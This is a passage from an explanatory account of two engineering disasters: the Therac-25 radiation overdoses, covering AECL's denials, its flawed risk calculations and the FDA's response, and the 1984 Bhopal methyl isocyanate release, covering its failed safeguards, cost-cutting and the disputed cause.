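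The console showed the operator a figure for the delivered dose that was far too low. The figure was believable, since users complained at a meeting later that year about faults that made the machine underdose by 10 to 30 per cent. A patient who receives too little radiation may not be cured, so an operator who believed the display had a good reason to continue.

Pressing "P" made some of the accidents worse. If AECL's estimates for the second Yakima accident are right, stopping after the first exposure would have halved the patient's dose, but only to about 50 times what the doctor had prescribed. The second Tyler patient died after a single exposure, so using the key more cautiously would not have saved him.

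The case for overtrust is stronger where people had evidence that did not come from the machine. The woman in Marietta said immediately that the beam had burned her, and the technician told her it couldn't have. Her doctors saw her injury and kept using the machine. Leveson and Turner point out that patients' reactions were the only real sign of how serious the problem was. Operators did respond to those reactions when they could. The Tyler operator went straight to the second patient when she heard him, and a working intercom might have stopped her from pressing "P" in the first accident.

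Some of this came from an effort to make the machine easier to use. Before AECL installed the first Therac-25, operators complained that entering a treatment plan took too long. AECL changed the software so that they could press return to copy the settings already entered in the treatment room, instead of typing them again at the console. Entering the settings twice had been a check against mistakes, and it lost most of its value when operators pressed return several times in quick succession.

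### AECL's figures and denials

AECL was much better placed than any clinic to see the pattern. By the end of February 1986, it had Still's questions, the Hamilton injury, the letter from Yakima and probably the Marietta lawsuit. Three unexplained burns at three clinics with the same machine were much harder to dismiss than one. FDA investigators found that AECL had no mechanism for following up reports of suspected accidents, which may be why its staff could truthfully have been unaware of one another's cases. If Hager's account is correct, the quality assurance manager is harder to excuse, because AECL had recalled the machine over the Hamilton injury only months earlier. He might have meant that AECL had never confirmed an overdose, but a clinic with an injured patient needed to know about suspected ones too.

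AECL's calculations supported its denials. Its 1983 analysis had left out software errors, and after the Hamilton overdose it told its customers how much safer the machine had become.

Leveson and Turner offer a guess about where the figure of five orders of magnitude came from. The usual probability of a microswitch failure is about 10⁻⁵, and AECL may have combined this with the probability that another safeguard also failed. If two independent switches must now fail together, for example, the probability is

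10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

which is 100,000 times lower than before. Such a calculation would apply only to overdoses caused by the switch. Suppose the switch was responsible for a fraction *f* of the total risk and the repair removed that part completely. The remaining risk is 1 − *f*, so the machine becomes safer by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f*)

If the switch accounted for half the risk, eliminating its failures would make the machine twice as safe, and if it accounted for 99 per cent, 100 times as safe. To support a figure of 100,000, AECL would have needed to know that everything else, including all the software, made up no more than one part in 100,000 of the risk, but it had not even established that the switch had failed at Hamilton.

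The switch theory was hard to disprove by testing, because a switch that fails briefly and then recovers leaves nothing for an engineer to find. The program read sensors and sent commands to motors, and almost any mistake it made could look like a momentary fault in one of these parts. To tell a software error from a hardware fault, investigators would have needed a log of what the computer had read and done, and the Therac-25 did not keep one. Even after the Tyler accidents showed that the software could cause an overdose, AECL investigated the hardware first after the second Yakima accident.

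AECL was slow to give up this way of reasoning. In the safety analysis it prepared for the FDA after the accidents, it assigned one failure rate to every kind of software error and justified that rate by the software's past performance. Leveson and Turner compare this to giving every possible failure of a car the same probability. They do credit the analysis with some caution, because AECL did not assume that other software would stop a dangerous sequence that software had started.

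### The regulators

American rules in the early 1980s did not require the FDA to examine every new medical device in detail. For the Therac-25, the FDA required only a *pre-market notification*, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to one already on sale. The Therac-25 gave patients much the same treatment as the Therac-20, and the important difference between the machines was what would happen if the software failed.

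Once a machine was in use, the FDA relied mainly on manufacturers to report problems. Manufacturers had to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them, but until Congress changed the law in 1990, hospitals did not have to report anything to the manufacturer or the FDA. A clinic could therefore decide that a burn had no known cause and take no further action.

The General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, criticised the arrangement in November 1989. Its report, also titled *Medical Devices*, found that only about a quarter of the manufacturers the FDA expected to hear from had reported in any given year since 1985. As the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported, the auditors also found that the FDA had learned of most of the problems behind recalls by means other than these reports. The FDA likewise first heard about the Therac-25 accidents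 in Tyler from the Texas health department.

Canadian officials came closer to the problem at an early stage. After the Hamilton accident, Gordon Symonds of the federal Radiation Protection Bureau examined the whole machine and found faults in both its hardware and its software. The clinic also hired a consultant, who concluded in September 1985 that the turntable needed a position sensor independent of the computer. On 8 November the bureau asked AECL to make changes. Two of the requests were particularly important:

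- AECL should install an independent interlock on the turntable.
- A dose-rate malfunction should suspend treatment, so that the operator could not simply press "P".

In January 1986 the Hamilton clinic's lawyer asked for the turntable sensor again and reported four more incidents with the turntable at the clinic. AECL did not install the sensor or turn the pauses into suspends, but it did reduce the number of times an operator could press "P" from five to three. Canadian law gave the bureau the power to require the changes, and Symonds said AECL would eventually have had to comply. The requests were still pending when the Tyler accidents changed everyone's priorities.

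The turntable interlock would probably have prevented the second Yakima accident, when the beam came on with the turntable in the field-light position. It probably would not have prevented the Tyler accidents, because there the turntable was in the position the operator had asked for and the beam settings were wrong. To catch that, the interlock would also have had to check the turntable's position against the beam settings.

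### The correction plan and the sixth accident

AECL reported the Tyler accidents to the FDA on 15 April 1986, four days after the second one. On the same day, it wrote to all its customers, telling them to remove the cap from the "cursor up" key and fix the contacts open with electrical tape. This temporary remedy kept operators from repeating the correction made at Tyler. On 2 May, the FDA declared the machine defective. It told AECL to write to customers again, because the first letter described neither the defect nor the danger and seemed more concerned about the inconvenience.

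The FDA also required a *corrective action plan*, a list of permanent changes that needed its approval. AECL sent the first version in June. The FDA rejected the plan or asked for more several times over the next year.

| AECL's submission | Main contents | FDA's response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1986 | Six changes, including a repair for the Tyler fault and a faster beam shutoff | Asked for details of the software and a test plan |
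| September 1986 | Description of the software, but no test plan | Asked for a fuller account of the accident and the program |
| November 1986 | Twelve more software changes and a test plan | Wanted dose errors to suspend treatment, clearer warnings, and tests after every software change |
| December 1986 | Suspends for dose errors and readable messages | After the January accident, required a hardware turntable interlock |
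| March 1987 | Repair for the Yakima fault and a turntable interlock | Found errors in the circuit description and questioned the sensor's reliability |
| May 1987 | Changes made after discussion with users | Approved the plan, subject to final tests and an independent safety analysis |
| July 1987 | Final version | Had already given verbal approval |

In its September reply, AECL said it had no single test plan because it had tested the hardware and software "separately and together over many years". It still claimed that its proposed changes made the machine safer "by many orders of magnitude". An FDA reviewer wrote in October that AECL needed to change its attitude to software quality.

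Meanwhile, clinics were still treating patients with machines that had only the temporary remedy. The second Yakima accident occurred on 17 January 1987. Four days later, the patient's burn developed the same striped pattern that the hospital had been unable to explain a year before. Staff re-examined the 1985 patient and found a chronic ulcer and dead tissue beneath her skin, which surgeons then repaired.

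The operator had accidentally left a piece of film under the second patient. The hospital's physicist exposed another film with the turntable in the field-light position, and the two seemed to match. The operator's mistake gave the hospital physical evidence of where the turntable had been, which nobody had for the earlier accidents.

AECL's quality assurance manager said that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented this accident if clinics had already installed them. That is doubtful, because the plan at that stage had no hardware interlock to keep the beam off when the turntable was in the field-light position, and the FDA now called the plan insufficient for that reason. If he was right, though, the FDA's demands for more detail left patients without partial protection while AECL and the FDA argued over the rest.

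A better criticism of the FDA is that it let routine treatment continue for nine months after declaring the machine defective. Leveson and Turner call its response impressive for an agency with little experience of such cases. They also note that regulators had to weigh the danger against the loss of a machine that was saving lives. That is a fair point about April 1986, when only one mechanism was known, but by February 1987 the FDA knew of several. One of its directors wrote that the agency could not find every way the software might fail. On 10 February the FDA asked AECL to recommend that clinics stop using the Therac-25 for routine treatment, and Canada did the same. The recommendation lasted until August.

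### What ended the accidents

For ten months AECL had answered reports of injuries by saying that the machine could not have caused them. After Hager's demonstration it could no longer say this, and within days it had reported to the FDA and written to its customers. Hager succeeded because he kept looking after AECL had said there was nothing to find, the operator remembered her keystrokes, and two accidents had followed the same steps.

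Therac-25 users also formed a group, which first met in the summer of 1986 at a conference of medical physicists. All of them complained about how little AECL had told them, and its representative replied that the company did not want to spread rumours. Some users had already added their own safeguards. The Vancouver clinic had installed an extra interlock, which AECL called redundant, but the other users disagreed. In the group's first newsletter, Still listed eight problems with the machine and asked whether it relied too much on software interlocks.

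In March 1987 the group met again, this time with AECL, regulators from both countries, and the clinics' technical and legal staff. They reviewed all six accidents and drew up a list of changes in order of priority. Symonds said they reached agreement in one day. AECL still refused to show users the source code, and said that independent evaluation of the software might not be possible. Its representative claimed that two outside experts had reviewed the software, but could not name them.

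The final plan was meant to protect patients even if mistakes remained in the program. A hardware circuit would cut off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation. A separate sensor would show the turntable's position, and the beam could not come on if the turntable was in the field-light position or between positions. Another interlock would check the setting of a bending magnet to make sure the target and flattener were in place for X-rays. Any dose-related interruption would suspend treatment, and operators would have to re-enter the settings.

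Even near the end, the FDA had reason to check AECL's work closely. AECL submitted test data as proof that the editing fault was gone, but a reviewer noticed that the data showed it was still there. AECL said a technician had filled in the form incorrectly and promised to repeat the test. The new hardware safeguards made a mistake like this less likely to kill someone. Ed Miller of the FDA wrote that he could not be certain all the software problems were gone, but was confident that the safeguards would prevent catastrophic results.

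### The case thirty years later

Leveson returned to the case in 2017 and found that industry had learned less from it than she had hoped. Radiotherapy machines were still giving overdoses. In some later accidents, investigators had blamed operators who had been unable to see an error message or respond to it. She had also reviewed newer control systems that let an operator silence an alarm without showing the next person that it was off. Her rule for designers is that it should be easy to put a machine into a safe state and hard to put it into a dangerous one, whereas the Therac-25 let operators resume treatment after an unexplained error by pressing one key.

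Computers in the 1980s had little memory for logs, and AECL gave this as its reason for not adding one to the Therac-25 when users asked. By 2017 many industries recorded so much data that the difficulty was noticing a dangerous trend before an accident.

Leveson's harshest criticism is of risk figures. In every software-related accident she had investigated or read about in thirty years, she writes, someone had used a probability calculation to persuade decision-makers that the accident could not happen. People often went on believing the number after the accident had shown it to be wrong. Her evidence covers only systems that had accidents and leaves out those where a good calculation helped to prevent one, so it does not show how often such calculations are right.

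As an alternative, she points to SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only verifiable evidence and does not allow probability predictions. The Navy lost about one submarine every three years before the programme began in 1963, and as of 2017 it had lost none that were in the programme. This record is encouraging, but the evidence rule was only one part of SUBSAFE, so we cannot tell how much it contributed.

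She also praises the FDA less than she and Turner did in 1993. She still finds its first response impressive, but she thinks its later follow-through was weak and focused more on reporting accidents than on preventing them.

*Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), in which a medical physicist describes the deaths of two patients, puts part of the blame on the poor user interface and obscure error message, along with the software bugs and the machine's failure to shut down permanently. Leveson and Turner had called the interface "a side issue". They were right about the first overdose at Tyler, which a better message could not have prevented because the message appeared only after the beam had fired. But after the machine displayed Malfunction 54 on 21 March, the clinic kept using it to treat patients for the rest of the day. A warning that the dose might be far too high would have given the staff a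 reason to stop, and to doubt AECL when it told them that an overdose was impossible.

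## Bhopal: the night of the gas release and the safeguards that failed

AECL ended the Therac-25 accidents by adding hardware safeguards that worked regardless of what the program did. The pesticide plant at Bhopal had relied on hardware safeguards from the start, and its accident involved no software fault. Operators ran the plant from a control room, where they read gauges, listened for alarms and filled in log sheets. For many tasks, they had to walk out into the plant to turn a valve. A few devices worked automatically, such as the controller that regulated the pressure in each storage tank.

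### Methyl isocyanate and the storage tanks

The plant made an insecticide called Sevin by reacting methyl isocyanate (MIC) with alpha-naphthol. MIC is a colourless, pungent liquid that burns easily and boils at 39°C. Its vapour is about twice as dense as air, so it tends to stay near the ground. Breathing it can fill the lungs with fluid. Ayres and Rohatgi (1987), in *Bhopal*, give the limit for MIC in workplace air as 0.02 parts per million, compared with 50 for carbon monoxide.

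The plant made all its MIC in one unit and used it up in another. Because part of the process ran in batches, the plant needed to keep a stock between the two. It stored this in three steel tanks, partly buried in concrete, each with a capacity of 57 cubic metres. Tank 619 was a spare for emergencies, and tanks 610 and 611 were meant to be no more than half full. On 2 December, tank 610 held about 41 tonnes. It was 70 per cent full according to Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985), a summary of Union Carbide's own investigation, and over 80 per cent full according to Macleod's *Impressions of Bhopal* (2014). The plant had stopped making MIC in October and was using up its stock.

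The French Ministry for Sustainable Development's *Release of toxic gases in a pesticide plant* points out that Sevin could also be made by combining the same raw materials in a different order, which produces a less toxic intermediate than MIC but costs more. Ayres and Rohatgi say instead that the industry chose MIC because the alternative would have required plants to store phosgene, itself a very poisonous gas. Neither reason explains why the plant needed as much as 41 tonnes of MIC in one tank.

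### A reaction that heats itself

MIC reacts with water and gives off heat and carbon dioxide. By Ayres and Rohatgi's figures, each kilogram of water reacts with about 6 kilograms of MIC and releases about 8,600 kilojoules, enough to bring 25 litres of water from room temperature to the boil. Union Carbide's investigators estimated that 450 to 900 kilograms of water had entered tank 610, while Macleod puts the amount at about a tonne.

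Even 900 kilograms of water would have reacted with less than 6 tonnes of the MIC. Most of the damage came from what the heat started:

1. As the tank warmed, MIC molecules began to join in threes to form a solid called a trimer. This reaction needs no water, and it gives off almost as much heat per kilogram of MIC as the reaction with water does.
2. The heat made the trimer form faster, which produced more heat. In very pure MIC, the reaction can go up to 200 times faster at 25°C than at 0°C.
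3. The tank also contained chloroform, a solvent left over from manufacture. Samples from a pipe that fed the tank contained 12 to 16 per cent, against a limit of 0.5 per cent. Hot chloroform breaks down and releases chloride, which corroded the steel, and the dissolved iron sped up the reactions again.
4. The remaining MIC boiled, and the vapour and carbon dioxide drove up the pressure.

During the runaway reaction, the temperature in the tank passed 200°C, and Ayres and Rohatgi infer from the cracked concrete that it approached 400°C.

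The evidence for this sequence comes mainly from the residue in the tank, about half of which was trimer. Chemists produced a similar residue by adding a single dose of water to MIC and chloroform. Macleod points out that this does not prove the water entered all at once, because other sequences might leave the same residue.

### The night of 2 to 3 December

At 22:20, the pressure in tank 610 was about 2 pounds per square inch (psi) above atmospheric pressure, compared with about 30 psi in a car tyre. The shift changed at 22:45. Workers were washing pipes with water elsewhere in the MIC unit that evening. Investigators still disagree about how water got into the tank.

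At about 23:00, the new control room operator saw that the pressure had risen to 10 psi. Over the next half-hour, workers' eyes began to sting, which suggested an MIC leak. They looked for it and found a steady drip on the outside of the unit. One of them told the supervisor at 23:45, but small leaks were common, and the supervisor decided to deal with it after the tea break.

Accounts of what happened after midnight differ by about 25 minutes. In Union Carbide's timetable, the operator saw the pressure at about 30 psi at 00:15, and it soon reached 55 psi, the top of the gauge's scale. Ayres and Rohatgi put the operator's check at 00:40, with the pressure approaching 40 psi and the temperature above 25°C, the highest the temperature gauge could show. Accounts also differ on whether the operator or the supervisor went out to the tank. Whoever went felt heat coming off it and heard it rumbling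 while the safety valve screeched.

At 40 psi, a thin disc sealing the tank from the vent pipes had burst and the safety valve had opened, as designed, to keep the tank from exploding. The gas passed through the scrubber, a tower meant to neutralise it, and escaped from a stack 30 to 40 metres above the ground. The tank survived. Union Carbide's investigators calculated that, to empty in two hours, it must have held an average pressure of about 180 psi, three times the pressure its makers had tested it to.

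The plant alarm sounded at 00:30 according to the French ministry, or at about 01:00 according to Union Carbide. Most of the 120 or so workers on site fled upwind. JPT's *Bhopal*, an analysis by a former Union Carbide employee, reports that none of the staff on duty died. At about 01:00, a crew turned fire hoses on the escaping gas and the tank.

Warmer air above the city kept the cloud from rising, and a light wind carried it south-east. Shanty towns stood against the plant's wall, and the railway station was less than 2 kilometres away. People woke with burning eyes and ran outside, into more of the gas. The police received their first calls at about 02:00. The safety valve closed again sometime between 01:30 and 02:30, when the pressure in the tank had dropped. By then the gas had spread over 20 to 50 square kilometres.

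### What the operators made of their gauges

The 10 psi reading at 23:00 was the first sign of the reaction on the control room's instruments. Ayres and Rohatgi report that the operator and the supervisor apparently assumed the gauge was faulty and did nothing. The gauge seems to have been right, which makes this the opposite of the overtrust at the Therac-25 clinics, where operators believed a display that was wrong.

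The operators had good reason to be sceptical of their instruments. The French ministry lists the tank's temperature, pressure and level indicators as defective. The pressure gauge was probably working, since its readings that night fit the course of the reaction, but the operators could not have known which instruments to trust.

Loss Prevention Bulletin gives a more ordinary explanation: 10 psi was within the permitted range of 2 to 25 psi, so the operator was justified in thinking it normal. The new shift may not have known that the pressure had been 2 psi forty minutes earlier. Both explanations may be true, since a reading within limits gives an operator little reason to check a doubtful gauge. The rise was more informative than the reading, because even a gauge that always reads too high shows when pressure is rising.

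The operators reportedly left the valve to the spare tank shut because they trusted its level gauge, which showed the tank to be about 20 per cent full. The tank held less than a tonne of MIC. When the control room operator tried to start the scrubber, its flow meter showed no flow, and he could not tell whether the pump or the meter had failed. The scrubber's operator refused to check the pump unless the supervisor came with him, and the supervisor declined. Union Carbide's investigators later concluded that the liquid probably had been flowing. The company had an interest in showing that its equipment worked, but the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) notes that the liquid in the scrubber was warm the next morning, as it would be if it had reacted with some of the gas.

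The workers' stinging eyes were better evidence of a leak than any of the gauges, because they did not depend on an instrument. But the staff were used to small leaks, so they did not treat the stinging as urgent either.

### Refrigeration, nitrogen and the temperature alarm

A refrigeration unit was supposed to keep the MIC at about 0°C. Union Carbide's sister plant in Institute always kept its MIC at or below 5°C. At Bhopal the unit had been off since June, and the MIC had been at roughly 15 to 20°C. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Calls ‘Deliberate’ Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster*, Union Carbide executives acknowledged that this violated the company's standards.

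The refrigeration unit could not have cooled the tank once the reaction was under way. It was rated at 30 tons of cooling, or about 380,000 kilojoules an hour. The reaction of 450 to 900 kilograms of water with MIC produces 3.9 to 7.7 million kilojoules, so the unit would have needed 10 to 20 hours to remove that heat, not counting the heat from trimer formation. Refrigeration would have helped mainly because the reaction would have started at a much lower temperature, where it is slower. Macleod thinks that with refrigeration and reliable temperature gauges, the operators might have had time to prevent the release.

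Nitrogen gas above the liquid in each tank kept out air, which could have let the MIC catch fire, and its slight pressure helped keep out contaminants. *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (Bloch and Vaughen, 2024) quotes India's Council of Scientific and Industrial Research, which found that tank 610 had no positive nitrogen pressure from 22 October to 2 December. Union Carbide's timetable lists the pressure as about 2 psi on 23 October, but also records that staff tried and failed to pressurise the tank on 30 November. A tank that can't hold pressure probably has a leak, and water may be able to enter where nitrogen escapes.

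Even at its normal pressure of 2 psi, the nitrogen could have held back a column of water only about 1.4 metres high. That was enough to stop moist air from drifting in, but not water from a hose or a pressurised pipe.

The temperature alarm should have given the earliest warning. According to *Rethinking Bhopal*, it was set to go off at 11°C. With the refrigeration off, the tank was always warmer than that, so staff disconnected the alarm to stop it from ringing constantly. They could have reset it to slightly above the tank's new usual temperature, but they didn't. Unlike the refrigeration unit, the alarm did not need more capacity to work that night.

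### The spare tank, scrubber and flare

Operators could have moved some of the MIC from tank 610 into the spare tank, which was the same size as the other two. Even if the spare tank's level gauge had been right, the tank would have had about 45 cubic metres free, enough for all of the roughly 40 in tank 610. But they would have had to begin early, because once the mixture was hot, moving it might only have continued the reaction in a second tank.

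The scrubber was an 18-metre tower in which caustic soda solution trickled down through ceramic packing and neutralised the gas as it rose. Staff had put the scrubber's pump on standby on 23 October, after MIC production stopped, and nobody checked the strength of the solution after that. The pump did not start automatically when the pressure in a tank rose, so someone had to switch it on.

Ayres and Rohatgi give the scrubber's full capacity as about 8 tonnes of MIC an hour. If 40 tonnes escaped over two hours, the average flow was

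40 tonnes ÷ 2 hours = 20 tonnes an hour

or 2.5 times what the scrubber could handle. In two hours at full capacity, it would have neutralised 16 tonnes and let 24 tonnes through. With the lowest estimate of the release, 27 tonnes, the flow was still 1.7 times the scrubber's capacity, and 11 tonnes would have escaped. For comparison, the European rules on major industrial hazards set their threshold for MIC at 0.15 tonnes.

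The scrubber would probably have performed worse than these figures suggest. JPT puts the gas flow at four to five times the design rate, or 32 to 40 tonnes an hour. At that rate, 40 tonnes would have escaped in little more than an hour, which is possible because the times are so uncertain. A scrubber also works less well when gas rushes through it, because less of the gas touches the liquid. The French ministry likewise concludes that the tower, whatever its condition, was too small for a release of this size.

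The flare tower was supposed to burn any gas that got past the scrubber. It could not that night because workers had removed a corroded section of the pipe leading to it. The French ministry dates the removal to a few days before the accident, while *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984*, a summary by the British safety regulator HSE, says the flare had been out of use for about three months. Union Carbide's investigators could not establish when the work began.

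Macleod thinks a working flare could have greatly reduced the harm and possibly prevented it. This is less certain than the scrubber's limits. The flare was mainly for burning waste gas from other parts of the plant, and the main accounts do not give its capacity, so it is unclear whether it could have burned 20 tonnes of MIC an hour.

### The water curtain and the siren

The last device that could act on the gas itself was a set of water jets. MIC also reacts with water in the air, so a curtain of spray can remove some of it. The designers had planned the curtain for spills near the ground. It reached 10 metres according to the French ministry, or 12 to 15 according to Ayres and Rohatgi, but the gas came out at least 30 metres up. A single jet could reach 35 metres if the others were off. That might have been high enough if the lower estimates of the stack's height are right, but one jet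 would have covered very little of the cloud. The National Research Council says the curtain was also corroded, but it would have been too low even in perfect condition.

The siren was meant to warn the staff and the people living nearby. It worked, but the operators hesitated to use it, and the public warning did not come until about 02:30, according to the French ministry. By then most or all of the gas had escaped. JPT reports that the plant told the public and the authorities nothing for about two hours.

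An earlier siren would have given people more time, but most did not know how to protect themselves. Macleod writes that many could have survived by staying indoors, or by covering the nose and mouth with a wet cloth and leaving across the wind instead of with it. The plant had no emergency plan for the area outside its walls, and nobody had told the neighbours about these precautions.

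## Bhopal: the decisions behind the disaster and the dispute over its cause

By December 1984, staff at the Bhopal plant had switched off the refrigeration unit, disconnected the temperature alarm and removed part of the pipe to the flare. The plant was losing money, and its owner was preparing to close it.

### Falling sales and spending cuts

Union Carbide India first used the Bhopal site to mix pesticides from stable ingredients bought from local suppliers, and sold the pesticides to the government for a campaign against malaria. Shrivastava, in *Long-term recovery from the Bhopal crisis*, explains that this market was already shrinking in the 1970s, because malaria was under control and more than 300 small firms were competing for sales. Partly to lower its costs, the company began making the ingredients itself, including MIC from around 1980.

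Bad weather and poor harvests then reduced demand further. According to JPT, the pesticide cost four times as much to make at Bhopal as in the United States. Managers cut spending from 1981, and in 1983 they introduced an "Operation Improvement Program". Macleod, writing in Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Remembering Bhopal* (2014), describes the program's cuts to staffing, maintenance and training as savage. By late 1984 the company had decided to shut the plant permanently and ship it out of India.

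A plant can lose money without becoming dangerous. In 1984 Macleod worked at a fertiliser factory in Scotland owned by the chemical company ICI. A few months after Bhopal, the head of ICI told staff that if the company could not afford to run a process safely, it should not run it. The factory was also losing money and closed its units one by one, but by her account it ran them properly until the end.

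### Leaking pumps and rusting pipes

Some of the trouble went back to the plant's construction. The design standard for MIC equipment prohibited carbon steel, because it rusts and rust makes MIC turn into solid trimer. The builders used it anyway for the pipes that carried MIC vapour, because it was cheaper than stainless steel. Kenneth Bloch, the process safety specialist behind *Rethinking Bhopal*, argues that this did little harm as long as nitrogen flowed through the pipes and kept out air. The flow stopped because of a problem with the pumps:

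1. The pumps that moved MIC out of the storage tanks leaked at the seals, each of them about once every 24 days on average. The leaks exposed workers to MIC, and the repairs were expensive.
2. Staff gave up on the pumps and pushed the MIC out with nitrogen pressure instead. To build up the pressure, they had to close the valves between the tanks and the vent pipes, so nitrogen no longer reached those pipes.
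3. Air got into the vent pipes and rusted them. Trimer formed on the rust and clogged them.
4. Workers flushed out the trimer with water, although water reacts violently with MIC. The pipes had no fittings for this, so workers removed pressure gauges and attached hoses in their place.

Bloch reconstructed this sequence decades later, partly from a discrepancy between two Union Carbide documents. Other engineers seem to accept the main steps. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Methyl Isocyanate Storage Tank Temperature Runaway* lists the leaking pumps, the nitrogen transfers and the routine flushing among the critical factors in the accident.

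Leaking seals may also explain why the refrigeration was off. JPT reports that the pump that circulated MIC through the refrigeration unit leaked too, and that the plant shut the unit down as a safety measure after one severe failure. Judith Hackitt, who chaired the British safety regulator HSE, writes in Loss Prevention Bulletin that the plant shut it down to save money. Both explanations may be true, since a more reliable pump would have cost money. The shutdown protected workers near the pump from small leaks, but it let the whole stock of MIC warm up, which made a large release more likely.

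The plant could have reduced that danger by using up its MIC quickly. But staff needed a nitrogen pressure of at least 14 psi to move MIC to the pesticide unit at a reasonable rate, and tank 610 would not hold pressure. Repeated attempts to transfer its contents apparently failed, and about 41 tonnes of MIC stayed in the tank for about six weeks. Macleod thinks local managers underestimated the danger of the stored chemicals once the MIC unit was idle.

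### The warnings

Managers had several warnings that the plant was unsafe. According to Macleod, a worker named Ashraf Mohammed Khan died in 1982 after an accident there. His family was still disputing the company's offer of compensation when the gas release killed his three-year-old son.

When leaders of the plant's union raised safety concerns, the company fired them. JPT, whose author worked for the parent company, instead blames the workers, saying that they distrusted management and covered up accidents and near misses. If both accounts are right, the firings probably encouraged the cover-ups, because workers had seen people fired for raising concerns.

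The parent company surveyed the plant's safety in 1982 and found defects. Macleod and Shrivastava both report that the company failed to act on the findings. A local journalist, Raj Keswani, also wrote repeatedly about the plant's dangers, without effect.

The most specific warning concerned the sister plant at Institute, West Virginia. On 11 September 1984, Union Carbide's management received a safety survey of the plant's MIC unit, whose blueprints the company had used to build Bhopal. According to *Rethinking Bhopal*, the surveyors described how cooling water could leak through a condenser into a storage tank and start a runaway reaction, and said that water had entered this way before, with less serious results. Water started a runaway reaction at Bhopal less than three months after management received the survey.

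The surveyors described what would follow once water reached the tank, though they did not predict how it would get in at Bhopal, where MIC production had stopped in October and the main theories of the accident do not involve the condenser. Anyone at Bhopal who had read the survey would have had good reason to reconnect the temperature alarm. Bloch's caution against judging people for what they could not have known applies less here, because the surveyors had described the danger before the accident.

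### Parent, subsidiary and government

Union Carbide Corporation owned 51 per cent of its Indian subsidiary. The design came from the parent's own plant, the subsidiary ran the Bhopal plant day to day, and Indian officials licensed it and were supposed to enforce safety standards. This made it easy for each party to blame the others.

JPT attributes the accident mainly to the plant's departures from its design and only in small part to the design itself, which puts most of the responsibility on the subsidiary. If Bloch is right about the pumps, though, staff departed from the design partly because some of its equipment did not work.

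The National Research Council, citing Broughton, reports that the local government knew about some of the plant's safety problems but was reluctant to enforce stronger standards because it feared losing a large employer. Macleod warns that a multinational that merely obeys local law may take advantage of weak enforcement, perhaps without realising it. She also thinks that nobody can run a complex project from a distant head office, and recommends a well-trained, properly funded local team working on site with experts from head office.

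The government also influenced who lived next to the plant. Bhopal grew from 102,000 people in 1961 to 670,000 in 1981, according to Shrivastava, and nearly a fifth of its residents lived in slums, many of them beside hazardous sites. The land around the plant was supposed to be an empty buffer. The company tried several times to have the shanty town there removed, but the people living in it could vote, and local politicians supported them. Even without the shanty town, the plant would have been close to the old town and the railway station.

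Nobody had prepared the plant's neighbours for a gas leak. Hackitt writes that neither the company nor the local hospitals had information on the dangers of MIC or how to treat people exposed to it. On the night of the leak, the police told residents to run, and many who did breathed in more gas. Published research on MIC took several days to reach Bhopal's doctors. The company may have kept quiet because a frank warning would have alarmed the neighbours and drawn attention to a plant that officials were reluctant to regulate, but this is a guess.

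In 1985, a leak of another chemical at the Institute plant put about 100 people in hospital. The following year, the US Congress passed a law that required companies to tell nearby communities about hazardous chemicals and required local authorities to plan for emergencies.

### Shrivastava and Weick on the organisation

Shrivastava, a management scholar, argues that the disaster had causes both inside the company and in the city around it. He lists 16 failures inside the plant, including staff cuts and top managers' ignorance of the hazards, and 6 outside it, including poor housing and an unprepared community.

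Shrivastava also compares how those involved saw the crisis. For the victims, it meant losing relatives, health and income. Union Carbide's officials regarded it as an unfortunate technological "incident" and concentrated on protecting the company's assets and reputation. The government had failed to keep the public safe and wanted to deflect responsibility. Shrivastava concludes that nobody can assign blame for such a crisis unambiguously, and that trying to do so distracts from understanding it.

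This explains why the parties described the same event so differently, but it helps less in deciding who should have acted. The residents had no control over the plant, whereas the company could have corrected most of the failures on Shrivastava's longer list.

The organisational theorist Karl Weick discusses Bhopal in *Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations* (1988), arguing that people work out what is happening partly by acting, and that their actions change the situation they are trying to understand. Managers' assumptions can change a situation too. Top managers thought the Bhopal plant was unimportant and gave it little money. As conditions got worse, workers stopped caring, and their indifference and the managers' cost-cutting reinforced each other.

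Weick's argument fits what happened at Bhopal between 1981 and 1984 and helps explain how a plant could become so dangerous without anyone choosing it. It is harder to show what the managers were thinking, because a small budget may mean that they considered the plant unimportant or just that it was losing money.

### How the water got in

Investigators agree that water entered tank 610 but disagree on how. Macleod sets out four theories. The two with the most support are the pipe-washing theory, which Indian investigators favoured, and Union Carbide's theory of sabotage.

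According to the pipe-washing theory, the water came from workers cleaning a filter on the evening of 2 December. They should first have inserted a *slip blind*, a metal plate that seals off a pipe, but did not. Macleod links the omission to cuts in the maintenance staff on each shift. The water backed up into a shared vent pipe, rose 7 metres and travelled about 150 metres to the tank. India's Council of Scientific and Industrial Research adopted this explanation in its official report, and the trial court later accepted it.

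The main objection is that the water probably did not have enough pressure to reach the tank. It needed about 10 psi to rise 7 metres, plus enough to overcome about 2 psi in the tank and the friction in a long pipe. An ordinary water supply can provide that pressure, but not if much of the water escapes on the way. There were also closed valves along the route, and investigators who drilled into the lowest point of the vent pipe two months later found no water.

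Macleod replies that nobody knows which valves workers opened and closed that night, and that the hot gas could have dried out the pipe. She also suggests that the water could have drained through leaking joints, but leaks would have made it harder for the water to reach the tank.

Kalelkar (1988), in *Investigation of Large-Magnitude Incidents*, presented the case for sabotage at a conference in London. He drew on an investigation that Union Carbide had commissioned from the consulting firm Arthur D. Little. In this account, a disgruntled worker deliberately ruined the batch by replacing a pressure gauge on tank 610 with a water hose. The evidence includes a missing gauge, a hose left running, signs that staff had altered the log sheets, and reports of a commotion during the tea break. JPT finds the theory convincing, partly because the designers had deliberately omitted any fitting that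 would let someone add water to the tank by mistake.

All of this evidence is circumstantial, and the workers on shift that night reject the sabotage theory. Bloch says workers often replaced gauges with hoses to flush the vent pipes. If he is right, a missing gauge and a running hose are weaker signs of sabotage than they seem. He considers the Arthur D. Little report credible on what happened but not on why. He has investigated hundreds of industrial incidents, and in his experience workers soon find out if a colleague has deliberately damaged a plant, and they report it.

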